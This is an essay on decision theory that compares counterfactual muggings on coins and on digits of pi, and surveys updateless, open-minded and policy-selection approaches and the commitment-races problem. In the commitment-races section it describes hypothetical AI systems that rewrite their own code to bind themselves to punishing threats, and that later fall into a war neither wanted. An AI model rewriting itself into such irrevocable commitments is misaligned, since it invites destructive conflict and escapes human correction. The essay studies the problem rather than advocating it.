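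The argument, probably Nesov's, comes from 2012 forum discussions of a bargaining problem by Wei Dai, who had first proposed updateless decision theory. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev mentions that Nesov had an idea for avoiding the conclusion that you must pay when a digit of pi replaces the coin toss, though Slepnev could not yet follow it. A long comment under the post develops this line of thought.

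The comment distinguishes uncertainty about which possible world you are in from uncertainty about what those worlds contain. If there are enough possible worlds, a given box is empty in some and full in others, so opening it tells you only which of them you might be in. But when you work out a sum, you learn what every working calculator in every possible world will display.

Updateless decision theory is better suited to a coin toss than to a digit of pi. It usually assumes an agent with more than enough computing power and a fixed collection of possible worlds. The agent picks the strategy that does best across all those worlds, and it uses observations only to look up which part of the strategy applies, not to reevaluate the strategy.

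Omega's bet on a digit of pi disrupts this arrangement, because Omega asks for $100 only if the digit is even, so the request itself gives the agent mathematical information. Once the agent takes this into account, it values paying at −$100, although it valued the same strategy at $4,950 at the start. The commenter did not know how an agent should balance the two points of view, but thought the answer to this puzzle seemed to be "don't pay up".

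You can also reach this answer by treating the choice as an agreement between you and a counterpart who saw the other result. You can base the agreement only on what you both know. After a coin toss, you know that it landed tails and your counterpart knows that it landed heads. If you each set your own result aside, you will agree on a policy of paying, and each of you can then look at your own coin to see what the policy requires. With a digit of pi, there is no such difference to set aside, because your counterpart can do the same arithmetic and must get the same answer. You both know that the digit is 8 and that a policy of paying loses $100.

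The agreement can use any mathematics that both parties can work out now, even if neither had done it when a promise was still possible. This differs from asking what you would have promised earlier. The agent therefore doesn't need the fixed "logical prior" that troubled Slepnev.

The weak point of the argument is its choice of counterpart. With the coin, the counterpart was someone who saw heads, so with the digit you would expect someone who calculated it and found it odd. The argument instead uses someone who agrees with you. Its original defender came to feel this difficulty himself. When others pressed him with the successor-program argument, he changed his mind more than once and ended up unsure of the right decision. Three years earlier, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* had treated the digit much more like the coin.

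### A coin that has already landed

Omega's coin had also landed before the conversation began, so tails is now as settled as the 8 in the 10,000th place of pi. We call a toss fifty-fifty because we group it with other tosses, made in slightly different ways, that we know equally little about. We could group the 10,000th digit with other remote digits in the same way. This seems right about probabilities, but someone who pays only on coins can accept it, because their claim is about which outcomes are worth caring about.

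A reply in *What's the deal with logical uncertainty?* distinguishes the coin from pi by logical consistency, without mentioning time. There is a logically consistent world in which you made all the same observations and the coin landed the other way, though it might need different physics, whereas no consistent world has a different pi. The reply adds that there may be some reasonable notion of a world with a different pi, but nobody knows how to construct it, and doing so would solve the problem of logical uncertainty.

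But a world can be consistent without existing. If there is only one world, and the coin landed tails, nobody anywhere collects the $10,000. Someone who pays on tails has then agreed to spend real money for the sake of people who don't exist, so we can fairly ask why they should refuse to pay when the other outcome is contradictory.

One answer is that an agent should care about what its map of the world describes, rather than about the statements in the map. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* used this argument to object to caring about mathematical statements in proportion to their starting probabilities. "The 10,000th digit of pi is odd" describes nothing, even if the agent once gave it a probability of one half. This explains why a contradiction might be worth nothing, but not why a merely possible world is worth something. To explain that, the defender also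 needs the premise that all consistent possibilities count, whether or not they are actual.

An example in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* counts against this view. A sweepstakes van comes to your house with the last two $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you, and it loses. He asks for his $100 back. One reader thought you still owed him the money, and another pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Suppose instead that a remote digit of pi had determined the winner. The debt seems just as binding, and "that ticket could never have won" would be a poor excuse for not paying.

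Bob's case is easier than Omega's, though, because he really is $100 poorer and you may want favors from him in the future. Someone who refuses Omega's bet on a digit of pi can therefore repay Bob without valuing impossible winnings.

### When the other copy is real

Talk of "where you are" fits best when both outcomes happen, as when Omega copies you overnight and asks the copy in the first room for $100. The $10,000 then goes to a real person in the second room, so you can have a reason to pay without being updateless, even if you know you are in the first room.

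How strong the reason is depends on how much you care about your copy. Suppose a dollar for your copy is worth *w* dollars to you. If your paying means that your copy gets the money, then paying is worth

10,000*w* − 100

which is positive whenever *w* is above 0.01. You only have to be willing to give up a little more than a cent so that your copy can have a dollar.

An agent that cares about its copy will pay only if it also thinks its choice is connected to what the copy receives. If Omega waits to see the agent's $100 before giving money to the copy in the other room, the payment causes the gift, and even a causal agent that cares about its copy will pay. If Omega has already acted on a prediction, the causal agent regards the gift as fixed and keeps its money. A functional agent can still pay, and so can an evidential agent, because its paying is evidence that Omega predicted it would.

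The same reasoning applies to a quantum coin if the many-worlds interpretation is right, except that Omega has to predict your choice instead of waiting to see it. Once the branches have separated, nothing you do on the tails branch affects the heads branch, so a causal agent will refuse however much it cares about its successor on the heads branch.

The decision also depends on the branches' weights. A fair quantum coin gives heads and tails equal weight, so for an agent that cares about its successors in proportion to weight, paying is worth $4,950, even after it sees tails. If the heads branches instead had a total weight of one in a thousand, the gain would count for 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 and the loss for 0.999 × $100 = $99.90, so the agent should keep its money.

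With an ordinary quantum coin, you could pay because a successor on another branch gets rich, or because paying was the best policy before you heard the result, so you can't tell which reason persuades you. Nesov's postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging* removes the first reason by making the coin land the same way on nearly every branch. An updateless agent that thought the coin was fair before it heard the result still pays.

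A classical coin may also have real winners, even without quantum branching, if the universe is large enough. Very far away there might be a person whose life has matched yours in every detail you know of, except that Omega's thumb moved slightly differently and the coin landed heads. That person gets $10,000 if people like you pay on tails, so you have the same reason to pay as you would if the winner were a copy of you in the next room. In a small universe with a single history, there is no such person, and only an updateless agent has a reason to pay on tails. Nesov's stipulation would have to exclude the distant winners as well, and his remark that "in all reality" Omega won't consider giving you the money suggests that he meant it to.

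Many people care more about themselves than about their copies, however exact. Before learning which room they are in, someone who cares only about their own bank balance favors a policy of paying, because it is worth $4,950 to them on average. When they learn that they are in the first room, they want to keep the $100, because "my bank balance" now refers to the balance of one particular person, who only loses by paying.

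Philosophers call preferences of this kind *indexical values*. An agent with indexical values would want to rewrite itself to remove them before it learns which room it is in. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent's values never shift in this way. The agent can care more about one copy than another, but it has to fix those weights in advance and keep them whatever it sees. How someone with ordinary human selfishness should choose is still an open problem.

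### Other agents, other digits

If distant people can give you a reason to pay when a coin lands tails, perhaps they can also give you a reason to pay when a digit of pi goes against you. In a large universe, other agents will face other digits, and about half of those digits will be odd. Your exact duplicates can't give you this reason, because they all face the 10,000th digit, which is 8, and lose.

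Suppose Omega uses the digit of pi at position 10,001, which is 5, for another person. She receives $10,000 if Omega predicts that she would have paid had the digit been even. She could never face an even digit at that position, but you are facing one at yours. If you both follow the same policy, she would have done whatever you do now.

The average gain of $4,950 for 1,000 such agents counts everybody's dollars equally, but the reason survives with much less generosity. Suppose you value a stranger's dollar at *w* dollars. There are 500 winners and, besides you, 499 losers, so if all of you choose alike, paying is worth

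−100 + 5,000,000*w* − 49,900*w*

to you. This is positive as soon as *w* is above about 0.00002. You would have to care about a stranger's dollar only as much as about a five-hundredth of a cent of your own, and in a larger universe even less would do.

The usual reply is that this changes the problem. The puzzle involves only you, Omega and one digit, but here you would be cooperating with the players of other games. An agent that keeps its $100 does as well as it can in each individual game. Doing well across all the games together is a separate problem, and the same agent might pay if it faced that one. One person who gave this reply wanted to restate the experiment to make its true scope explicit.

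This reply succeeds as a defense of the theory. The winners in the large universe are real people with real odd digits, so paying for their sake doesn't involve valuing an impossible world. The commenter who raised the point about other games said much the same about Wei Dai's problem, in which Omega lets one of two agents choose between a modest gain for itself and a huge gain for the other. The commenter thought the case for cooperating would be just as strong if Omega ignored pi and made the offer to one of the first two suitable agents it found.

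In practice, though, the reply considerably weakens the distinction between the coin and the digit. If the universe is large and full of similar bets, an agent that cares even slightly about distant strangers has a reason to pay in both cases. The main difference is that this reason is more secure with a coin. The winners can be your exact duplicates up to the moment of the toss, so you can be confident that they share your policy. With digits, the winners face a different problem, so you need another reason to think they choose as you do.

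The reason can also fail because of what the agents want. In Wei Dai's problem they want paperclips or staples. The same commenter, writing under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, pointed out that if you want more paperclips and fewer staples, and the agents you help want the opposite, a loss in one place cancels each gain in another. He also thought his argument worked only because paperclips have nothing to do with the millionth digit of pi, and he wondered what would happen if the agents wanted pieces of paper saying that the digit was odd.

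### Updating on computations but not on observations

The distinction between where you are and what exists suggests designing agents that update on their computations but not on their observations. Such an agent chooses its policy using its starting beliefs about the world and all the mathematics it has worked out so far.

This view keeps much of what makes updatelessness attractive. The agent pays Parfit's driver, because arriving in town is an observation. It pays Omega on tails for the same reason, and it hides a low card in Alice's card game. It differs from a fully updateless agent only when it has calculated something that changes the value of its policy.

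Supporters of the rule claim that it never penalizes clear thinking. An agent that is updateless about mathematics has to follow a policy it chose when it understood less, even if it later discovers that the policy rested on a mistake. An agent that follows the rule revises its policy whenever it works out something relevant.

They also claim that the rule limits how far back a commitment race can go. In such a race, each side gains by binding itself before it learns or thinks about what the other will do. An agent that honors whatever it would have chosen before thinking can always go back to a more ignorant point of view. An agent that follows the rule can set aside everything it has observed, but it keeps its mathematical knowledge, so it can't gain an advantage by pretending not to have thought.

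The claim about clear thinking is too strong as it stands. Suppose Omega announces that the digit is 8. The announcement is an observation, so an agent that applies the rule strictly doesn't update on it. Until the agent calculates the digit itself, it gives the two parities even odds and pays. If it does the calculation, it refuses. The agent can foresee all this before calculating. Staying ignorant is worth $4,950 to it, while checking Omega's arithmetic is worth nothing, so it has a strong reason not to do the calculation.

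Calculating the digit first and hoping to win either way fails here too. If the digit is odd, Omega still wants to know what you would do if it were even, and you have already decided to refuse in that case.

One proponent of the rule accepts that it does badly in worlds with many logical muggings. Each mugging costs the agent $4,950 on average, compared with a policy of paying. The proponent doubts that such worlds are common and thinks that being updateless about logic causes much worse problems. An agent that expects a logical mugging could also bind itself beforehand, for instance by building another agent to face Omega.

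Critics answer that the agent would have to choose this commitment before it had thought much about the situation, so it might choose badly. The proponent offers commitments only as a patch, like the one an evidential agent would use if it regularly faced transparent Newcomb boxes. The critics also suspect that bargaining often has the same structure as a logical mugging, even without Omega. The proponent asks for a bargaining case in which being updateless about logic helps, since the examples given seem mostly to show it causing disasters.

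The cost also depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. We can apply the idea to digits. If a fraction *p* of the predictors you might meet are No-megas and the rest are Omegas, then paying is the better policy when

4,950(1 − *p*) > 10,000*p*

that is, when *p* is below about 0.33. An agent that refuses on digits comes out ahead if more than a third of these predictors reward refusal. Nobody has any evidence about the true fraction, so it is hard to say how much the rule would cost.

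### Is reading a calculator an observation?

The rule needs a boundary between computing and observing, and some critics doubt that there is a sharp one. They cite the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that nobody had found a good way to separate statements that are true by meaning alone from those that depend on how the world is. He held that our beliefs form a web that we test against experience as a whole, and that we could revise any of them, even the laws of logic, if experience gave us enough reason to. If that is right, no belief is purely a matter of computation.

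In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, the commenter who compared boxes with calculators had already conceded something similar. He saw no clear line between the two. Whether an observation is more like opening a box or reading a calculator depends on which possible worlds the agent considers and what probabilities it gives them.

A practical reply is that the designer can draw the line between observation and computation. The designer gives the agent starting beliefs about the universe and an input channel, such as a camera. Whatever comes through the channel counts as an observation, and whatever the agent derives internally counts as a computation. This requires no theory of meaning, and even a critic who cited Quine acknowledged that the philosophical problem might not matter in practice.

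Another reply is that a fact counts as mathematical if unlimited computing power could reveal it, however a particular agent learns it.

These replies differ when the agent learns the digit from a calculator. Suppose the agent reads through its camera, on the calculator's display, that the 10,000th digit is 8. On the practical reply, this is an observation because it came through the camera, so the agent pays. If an engineer wires the same calculator into the agent's processor, the result becomes a computation, and the agent refuses. On the reply from unlimited computing power, the agent should refuse in both cases because the digit is a mathematical fact either way.

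The original argument favors refusing in both cases. If no world has an odd digit in that position, it can't matter whether you worked this out with a pencil or read it off a screen. But the agent then has to treat some of its observations as evidence about mathematics and judge how much to trust each calculator. The designer's line avoids that work, but it makes a $100 decision depend on where someone put the wiring. Two agents with different wiring could even disagree about which of their commitments still bind them, though the rule's proponent thought they could simply talk through the borderline cases.

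## The view that there is no fixed line, and the problem of commitment races

The rule of updating on computations but not on observations uses a fact's kind to decide whether an agent should update on it. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no such rule can succeed, because an agent has both a reason to use each fact and a reason to ignore it. Which reason is stronger depends on what the agent expects to face, so agents with different expectations will ignore different facts.

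### What it costs to use a fact

If Omega may one day offer you the usual bet on the trillionth digit of pi, you do better if your willingness to pay doesn't depend on the digit. But the digit may also be useful to know. A quiz host might offer a prize for naming it, or working it out might teach you some mathematics that helps you elsewhere. Standard results on the value of information show that learning helps in a wide range of ordinary choices.

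Nobody can list every situation they will face. You don't know which bets predictors will offer or which facts those bets will depend on, and some of those facts you have never thought of. So you need a general habit, and any habit will serve you badly in some situation. Soto grants that if you did have a complete list, you could keep both benefits by resolving to use the digit for the quiz and ignore it when Omega asks.

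Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't give you a third option besides using a fact or ignoring it. Suppose you calculate the digit, find that it is even, and then hear Omega's request. If you take the digit into account when deciding whether to use it, you will see that ignoring it costs $100, so you will refuse. If you leave the digit out of that decision, you are following a policy that you could have fixed without knowing the digit, which is what an updateless agent does.

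A completely updateless agent would decide all its future actions now, while a completely updateful one would decide none of them in advance. Countless theories lie in between, under each of which the agent uses some facts and ignores others. These theories don't form a single scale, since an agent might ignore coins and use digits under one theory and do the reverse under another. Soto claims that only an agent's own beliefs can pick out one of these theories as the best.

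### A race in the game of Chicken

Omega's bet may seem too odd to build a general theory on, but Soto thinks that dealings between agents with conflicting aims often have the same structure. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can either swerve or dare the other to. Suppose Ann and Ben score the results like this, with Ann's score first:

| | Ben swerves | Ben dares |
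|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Ann dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. Ann could therefore wait to see what Ben does before she chooses, which guarantees that they never crash. But if Ben knows her plan, he knows he can make her swerve by daring. He will therefore dare, and she will get −1 while he gets 0.

Suppose instead that Ann throws her steering wheel out of the window while Ben watches. She will now dare no matter what he does, so he swerves and she gets 0. She wins because she can no longer respond to him. If Ben throws out his own wheel at the same moment, neither can respond to the other, and both get −10.

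Whether Ann should bind herself depends on the probability *q* she gives to Ben having already done so without knowing about her. Adapting to Ben gets her −1 whether he has bound himself or not. Binding herself gets her −10 if he has and 0 if he hasn't. That averages −10*q*, so binding looks better whenever *q* is below 1/10. If each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already done so, each expects to lose half a point by binding and a whole point by adapting, so both bind themselves and they crash.

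Those beliefs were badly wrong, and sensible agents might not hold them. If Ann knew that Ben reasoned just as she did, she could see that he was about to bind himself too. Soto accepts that the beliefs needed for a crash may be unusual, but he worries that an agent might notice very early that going first is an advantage, while its beliefs about others are still poor.

Kokotajlo (2019) named this problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, although people had been discussing it since at least 2009. He describes agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies. For example, even an agent of this kind won't hand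 its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if doing so will invite more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough, reputation may matter too little to restrain them.

Which commitment comes "first" can depend on the order in which each agent learns about the others, rather than on clock time. An agent submits to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. A commitment made yesterday therefore doesn't influence an agent that bound itself last week, or one that binds itself tomorrow without having heard of it.

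Commitments that sound reasonable can also cause a crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

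The two standards can differ by a lot. Suppose the systems have 100 units to divide, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If the first asks for 67 and the second for 50, each is asking for what it considers fair and sees the other as a bully. When they meet, perhaps years later, their commitments lead them into a war neither wanted.

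Threats of this kind are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo doesn't find this reassuring, because people can't easily bind themselves, whereas a program can do it by changing its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it.

### Why thinking can lose the race

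Ann can't work out how a coin will land by thinking, so a coin that Ben will toss on Friday gives her no reason to hurry. But if Ben reasons from facts that Ann also knows, his decision is the output of a calculation, much like a digit of pi that she hasn't computed. She can work it out early by simulating him in detail, or just by considering what someone in his position has reason to do.

This makes thinking risky. Suppose Ann keeps thinking and concludes that Ben will dare. She will then swerve, because −1 is better than −10. If Ben can foresee that she will think it through and give way, he has good reason to dare. She would have done better to bind herself before she reached any conclusion about him. Ben can reason about her in the same way, so each wants to stop thinking before the other does. Demski calls this a race to make the most uninformed decision.

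Observations can start a race too, since Ann may want to bind herself before she looks at what Ben has done. But she can put off looking and think for as long as she likes. She can't avoid learning a logical fact in the same way, because she may work out what Ben will do while thinking about which commitment to make. Kokotajlo points out that real agents don't know everything that follows from what they know, so they have to decide how long to study game theory and other agents' programs before they commit.

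Using a physical source of randomness in the game does not remove the problem. Ann and Ben might agree to let a quantum measurement decide who swerves, but each would still have to judge whether the other will honor the result, which again depends on how the other reasons.

An agent that updates on its computations would drop out of the race, but it would swerve whenever it worked out that Ben will dare. Soto objects that this restraint is attractive only if the agent is confident that others will show it too. Even if everyone agreed on which facts count as mathematical, some agents might still bind themselves before thinking because it seemed advantageous, and the restrained agent would keep giving way to them.

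It is also unclear which habit would survive in the long run. An agent that binds itself early risks a great deal on its first guess about other agents, and if it does so repeatedly, a wrong guess may eventually ruin it even if the odds look good each time. An agent that adapts never crashes, but others may exploit it repeatedly until it has little left. Soto mentions both effects and doesn't claim to know which is larger.

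### Yudkowsky's reply to Soto

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed functional decision theory with Soares, does not think an updateless agent would be afraid to learn. Such an agent responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so the news can't make it act against that earlier self's wishes. He thinks it never needs to stay ignorant unless it faces a perverse agent that punishes others simply for having learned something, and that the punisher would lose by doing so.

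The digit-of-pi example supports his view, because only an agent that updates on its computations has a reason to avoid calculating the digit. A fully updateless agent can calculate it at any time and still pay.

Soto agreed, and said he had caricatured the updateless agent to illustrate his point, which concerns the facts an agent lets its actions depend on, regardless of what it knows. In Chicken, an updateless Ann might adopt the policy of daring no matter what she learns about Ben. She can then study him as closely as she likes, and will drive into him even if she discovers that he has thrown out his steering wheel. If her policy had been to swerve on learning this, Ben could have exploited it. She has to choose between these policies using her starting beliefs, and Ben may start with different ones.

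So Yudkowsky is right that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, but this does not prevent the crash. The agents would also need starting beliefs that lead them to compatible policies, and Soto says he has seen no convincing argument that they would have such beliefs.

Soto doubts that high intelligence is enough for agents to find a way to cooperate, because the task gets harder as the agents improve. Similarly, getting stronger makes it easier for a Go program to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat each other, and which of these grows faster is an open question.

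### Choosing a policy after a little thought

An agent could think for a while and then choose a policy, which might avoid both the recklessness of committing at once and the risk of being exploited if it thinks everything through first. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) makes this idea precise. His agent is a logical inductor, a reasoner whose probabilities behave like market prices. It will eventually think for *n* stages, but it chooses its policy after a much smaller number, *f*(*n*). The policy is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as input and outputs an action.

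For example, if *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, an agent that will think for a million stages chooses its policy after about 20. What it learns later can affect its actions only in ways the policy allows.

In Omega's bet on a digit of pi, this agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard to compute by stage *f*(*n*) and to refuse otherwise. It therefore treats an early digit like a coin it had already seen when it chose its policy, and a very remote digit like a coin that hasn't landed yet.

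The method also works against some predictors that are weaker than the agent. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem has less time to think than the agent. The agent can work out what the predictor has done, but if it then takes both boxes, the predictor may have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor has time to work it out and respond, so the agent does best with a policy of taking one box.

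If *f* grows more slowly, the agent pays on easier digits but takes longer to form beliefs sensible enough for choosing good policies. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" and said that it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. In Chicken, the choice of *f* could bring back the commitment race. If Ben can work out Ann's policy before he chooses his own, he may have to adapt to it, so each has a reason to choose earlier, and with less knowledge, than the other.

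A commenter, Richard Ngo, suggested that an agent choose in steps, deciding very early how it should select its policy later. Soto answered that extra steps give more protection against harmful knowledge but leave the first decision to a reasoner who knows even less. Demski had described two dangers, choosing while early beliefs are still chaotic and choosing after learning too much. Soto sees these as too little and too much updating, and holds that no general method can avoid both.

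Demski also found a problem that a slower *f* does not seem to solve. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, meaning a random action taken to learn. Crossing is worth 10 if the agent does it deliberately and 0 if it is an experiment, while staying put is worth 5. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing yields 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing would yield 0. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing yields 0 and never crosses on purpose. A smaller *f*(*n*) only delays when the agent finds the proof. Demski had not fully checked the argument, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

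### The same coin every week

Seven years later, Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) questioned whether an agent should stay updateless about any particular fact forever. Demski imagines that Omega's coin comes up tails and you pay the $100. The next week Omega returns and asks for another $100 over the same toss, and it will come back every week from then on. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for every week in which it predicted you would pay on tails.

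An updateless agent keeps paying because its calculation from before the toss gives the same answer each week. By the hundredth week you have paid $10,000. Demski expects many people to feel foolish at that point, and to feel worse if Omega has been using the same digit of pi every week.

Some commenters disagreed. One would pay on every visit for a coin but leaned toward never paying for a digit. Another thought the story was no different from a single visit at which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and since Demski assumes each dollar is worth the same, it is hard to see why spreading the payments out should matter. This commenter later said the story convinces only people who already share the intuition.

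Demski's other example is stronger. Suppose you began life thinking you were equally likely to be on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose overall policy is updateful. If Omega's bet is the only other thing at stake, a policy of paying on Earth is worth 0.5 × $4,950, or $2,475. A policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards would give you. If they would give you more than $4,950, you should refuse Omega, even after decades on Earth with no sign of Lizard World. An updateless agent pays Omega only if its starting beliefs contain nothing like this, and an agent that can learn about many possible worlds needs starting beliefs broad enough to include many absurd possibilities.

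One reader replied that bad starting beliefs cause trouble for ordinary agents too. For example, an ordinary agent might be convinced that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed but thought that updateless agents have the problem worse. Evidence that it lives on Earth is enough to stop an ordinary agent from caring about the lizards, but not an updateless one. Another reader suggested that imaginary worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, though he still doubted that everything would cancel.

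To limit the damage, Demski considers a condition called *Eventual Learning*. At time *t*, the agent follows the policy that looks best given what it had learned by an earlier time *f*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) increases without limit. The agent therefore eventually uses everything it learns, but only after a delay. With a delay of 52 weeks, for example, you would pay Omega for a year, lose $5,200 and then stop. Before the toss, this policy is worth 52 × $4,950, or $257,400. Demski uses the condition to show what an agent gives up by never learning, and does not insist that rational agents must satisfy it.

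The condition is the same for a coin and a digit, but the delay can start at different times. You learn how the coin landed when Omega tells you. But you might have calculated the digit long before Omega's first visit, and if you did so more than a year earlier, you will pay nothing.

### When the agent is learning what it values

An updateless agent can still learn in many situations, because its policy can tell it to do different things after different observations. A reader pressed Demski on this point, and his answer was an agent that doesn't know whether it values puppies or rainbows. It gives each an even chance and will later see evidence that settles the question. Rainbows are easier to make, so it can produce 100 units of value if rainbows are what matter and only 90 if puppies are. Following the evidence is worth

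0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95

while making rainbows regardless is worth 50. The updateless agent follows the evidence, and there is no problem.

Now suppose that each possible set of values also gives weight to what the agent would have made if the evidence had gone the other way. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbors. If rainbows matter, they now matter equally in both cases, so always making rainbows is worth 200 units under that hypothesis and 100 averaged over the two hypotheses. Following the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after it finds out that it values puppies.

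Demski thinks we are in a similar position with our starting beliefs. We don't know exactly what they are or which ones we would endorse on reflection, so we should let ourselves learn this, even if we are updateless about coins. Soto asked why this kind of learning should be any safer than other kinds. Another agent could exploit a change in which beliefs we endorse just like any other change.

### Paying some of the time

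Demski answered that an agent could give in to Omega on some occasions and refuse on others. He illustrated this with a bargain between the two outcomes of the coin flip. Omega will visit five times, and you start with $500. Suppose you choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of your final wealth after heads and your final wealth after tails.

| Times you pay | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
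|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best number is two. Demski admits that the idea needs a lot more work. In particular, the version of you who sees tails gets nothing in return for paying and has no reason to bargain, unless the payments are part of a larger deal.

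The result also depends heavily on how much money you have. If you start with $1,000 instead of $500, you should pay all five times, because that gives a product of 25.5 million, compared with 24.6 million for paying four times. The risk of leaving one version of you with nothing limits how many times you should pay, and the same limit would apply if Omega had used a digit of pi.

Soto did not think that this escaped the trade-off. He had said that an agent can't both use the result of the toss and ignore it, and Demski replied that it could use the result on some visits and ignore it on others. Soto answered that the agent must still do one or the other on each visit. The two positions are compatible, as Demski pointed out, but only Soto's applies to a game that the agent plays once.

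### Changing your mind about what was possible

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) look at a narrower kind of learning, in which an agent thinks of a possibility it had never considered. They use Chicken with the same scores of 0, −1 and −10. Ann faces a predictor who moves first, foresees her policy perfectly and chooses the best reply to it. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor swerves.

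Then they add a crazy predictor, who dares no matter what. If Ann assigns this type probability *p*, a policy of always daring is worth −10*p* to her. A policy of swerving when she sees the predictor dare gets her −1 against either type, so she should choose it if *p* is above 1/10.

But suppose Ann has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always daring, is surprised when the predictor dares, and only then considers that some predictors might be crazy. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores this possibility and crashes. An *open-minded* one asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. She swerves if she settles on one half, since always daring would then have been worth −5, but dares if she settles on 5%.

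She is still updateless, because she doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence that this predictor is crazy. She only corrects her list of possibilities.

If a normal predictor foresees that Ann will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1 from an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. The paper also describes an agent that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would make it exploitable, but favors the exploitable version. By Ann's corrected beliefs, swerving was the better policy from the beginning, even though it occasionally loses to a normal predictor.

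Kokotajlo, commenting under *Open-minded updatelessness*, thought this brought the race back. If agents revise their starting beliefs when they see unexpected behavior, others will commit to strange behavior to cause the revision. The authors replied that such behavior can only make agents aware of things they would have wanted to know from the start. Kokotajlo answered that the same is true of ordinary threats. Someone who gives in to a threat would also have wanted to give in had they known about it from the start, yet they are still worse off for being the kind of person others threaten.

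His other objection is that being updateless about observations would not end commitment races, because agents also build up their hypotheses gradually by reasoning. He wrote his 2019 post after realizing this. He still found it plausible that being updateless about observations but not about logic would at least reduce the problem.

Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty for later work, but the exchange shows where their approach leads. An open-minded agent that learns of a mathematical statement and its proof at the same moment should ask what probability it would have given the statement before seeing the proof, and act on the policy that was best then. It would therefore pay Omega when the problem uses a digit. But this requires a way to decide what the earlier probability should have been, and Macé and colleagues agree that nobody has a good general method.

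### How far back to go

A 2025 essay, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, discusses from what moment an updateless agent should choose its commitments. Its author asked many updateless decision theorists and found no agreement. The strictest answer is to go back to before the agent existed, because others may have studied its code when deciding whether to create it. But from that standpoint the agent knows only what pure reason can reveal about the universe, and any error in its starting beliefs can affect everything it does.

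Being updateless about logic makes this worse, because the agent's early mistakes in mathematics would bind it forever too. The author would not build a robot that way. One possible remedy is to give the agent starting beliefs under which almost every commitment looks bad until it becomes intelligent, but nobody has shown how to construct them.

The essay's alternative is "Son of EDT", an evidential agent that binds itself to handle the problems it foresees, using everything it knows at the time. The danger is that it could start rewriting itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. The author hopes that it would have to do a lot of mathematics before seeing any reason to rewrite itself, and would be wiser by then. The game of Chicken casts some doubt on this, because the argument for binding yourself first takes only a few lines, and an agent could find it long before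 it understood much about the other drivers.

In 2024, Demski argued that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their decision theory if they could rewrite themselves. *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, began to fill that gap the following year. Such results need assumptions about which facts an agent's choices are linked to, and a commenter on Demski's essay gave an example of how these assumptions could fail. A person who programs an AI to take some action is probably making a choice that resembles other people's choices. If the AI instead decides for itself a thousand years later, its choice may resemble those of other advanced AIs. The two decisions could therefore have different consequences even if they select the same action.

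Soto would rather stop searching for a general rule and study particular cases. An agent may notice that learning about some subjects rarely weakens its position, and it can then learn about those freely. Whether remote digits of pi are one of these subjects would depend on how many predictors are likely to bet on those digits.

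## Whether "if the digit had been odd" has an answer

To bet on a digit of pi, a predictor has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. The 10,001st digit is 5, so in a bet on that digit Omega owes you $10,000 if you would have paid the $100 had it been even. Omega can't find this out by running an exact copy of you, because the copy would calculate the digit and get 5. Omega has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false. Decision theorists call such a supposition a *counterlogical*, and they disagree about whether it leads to a definite answer.

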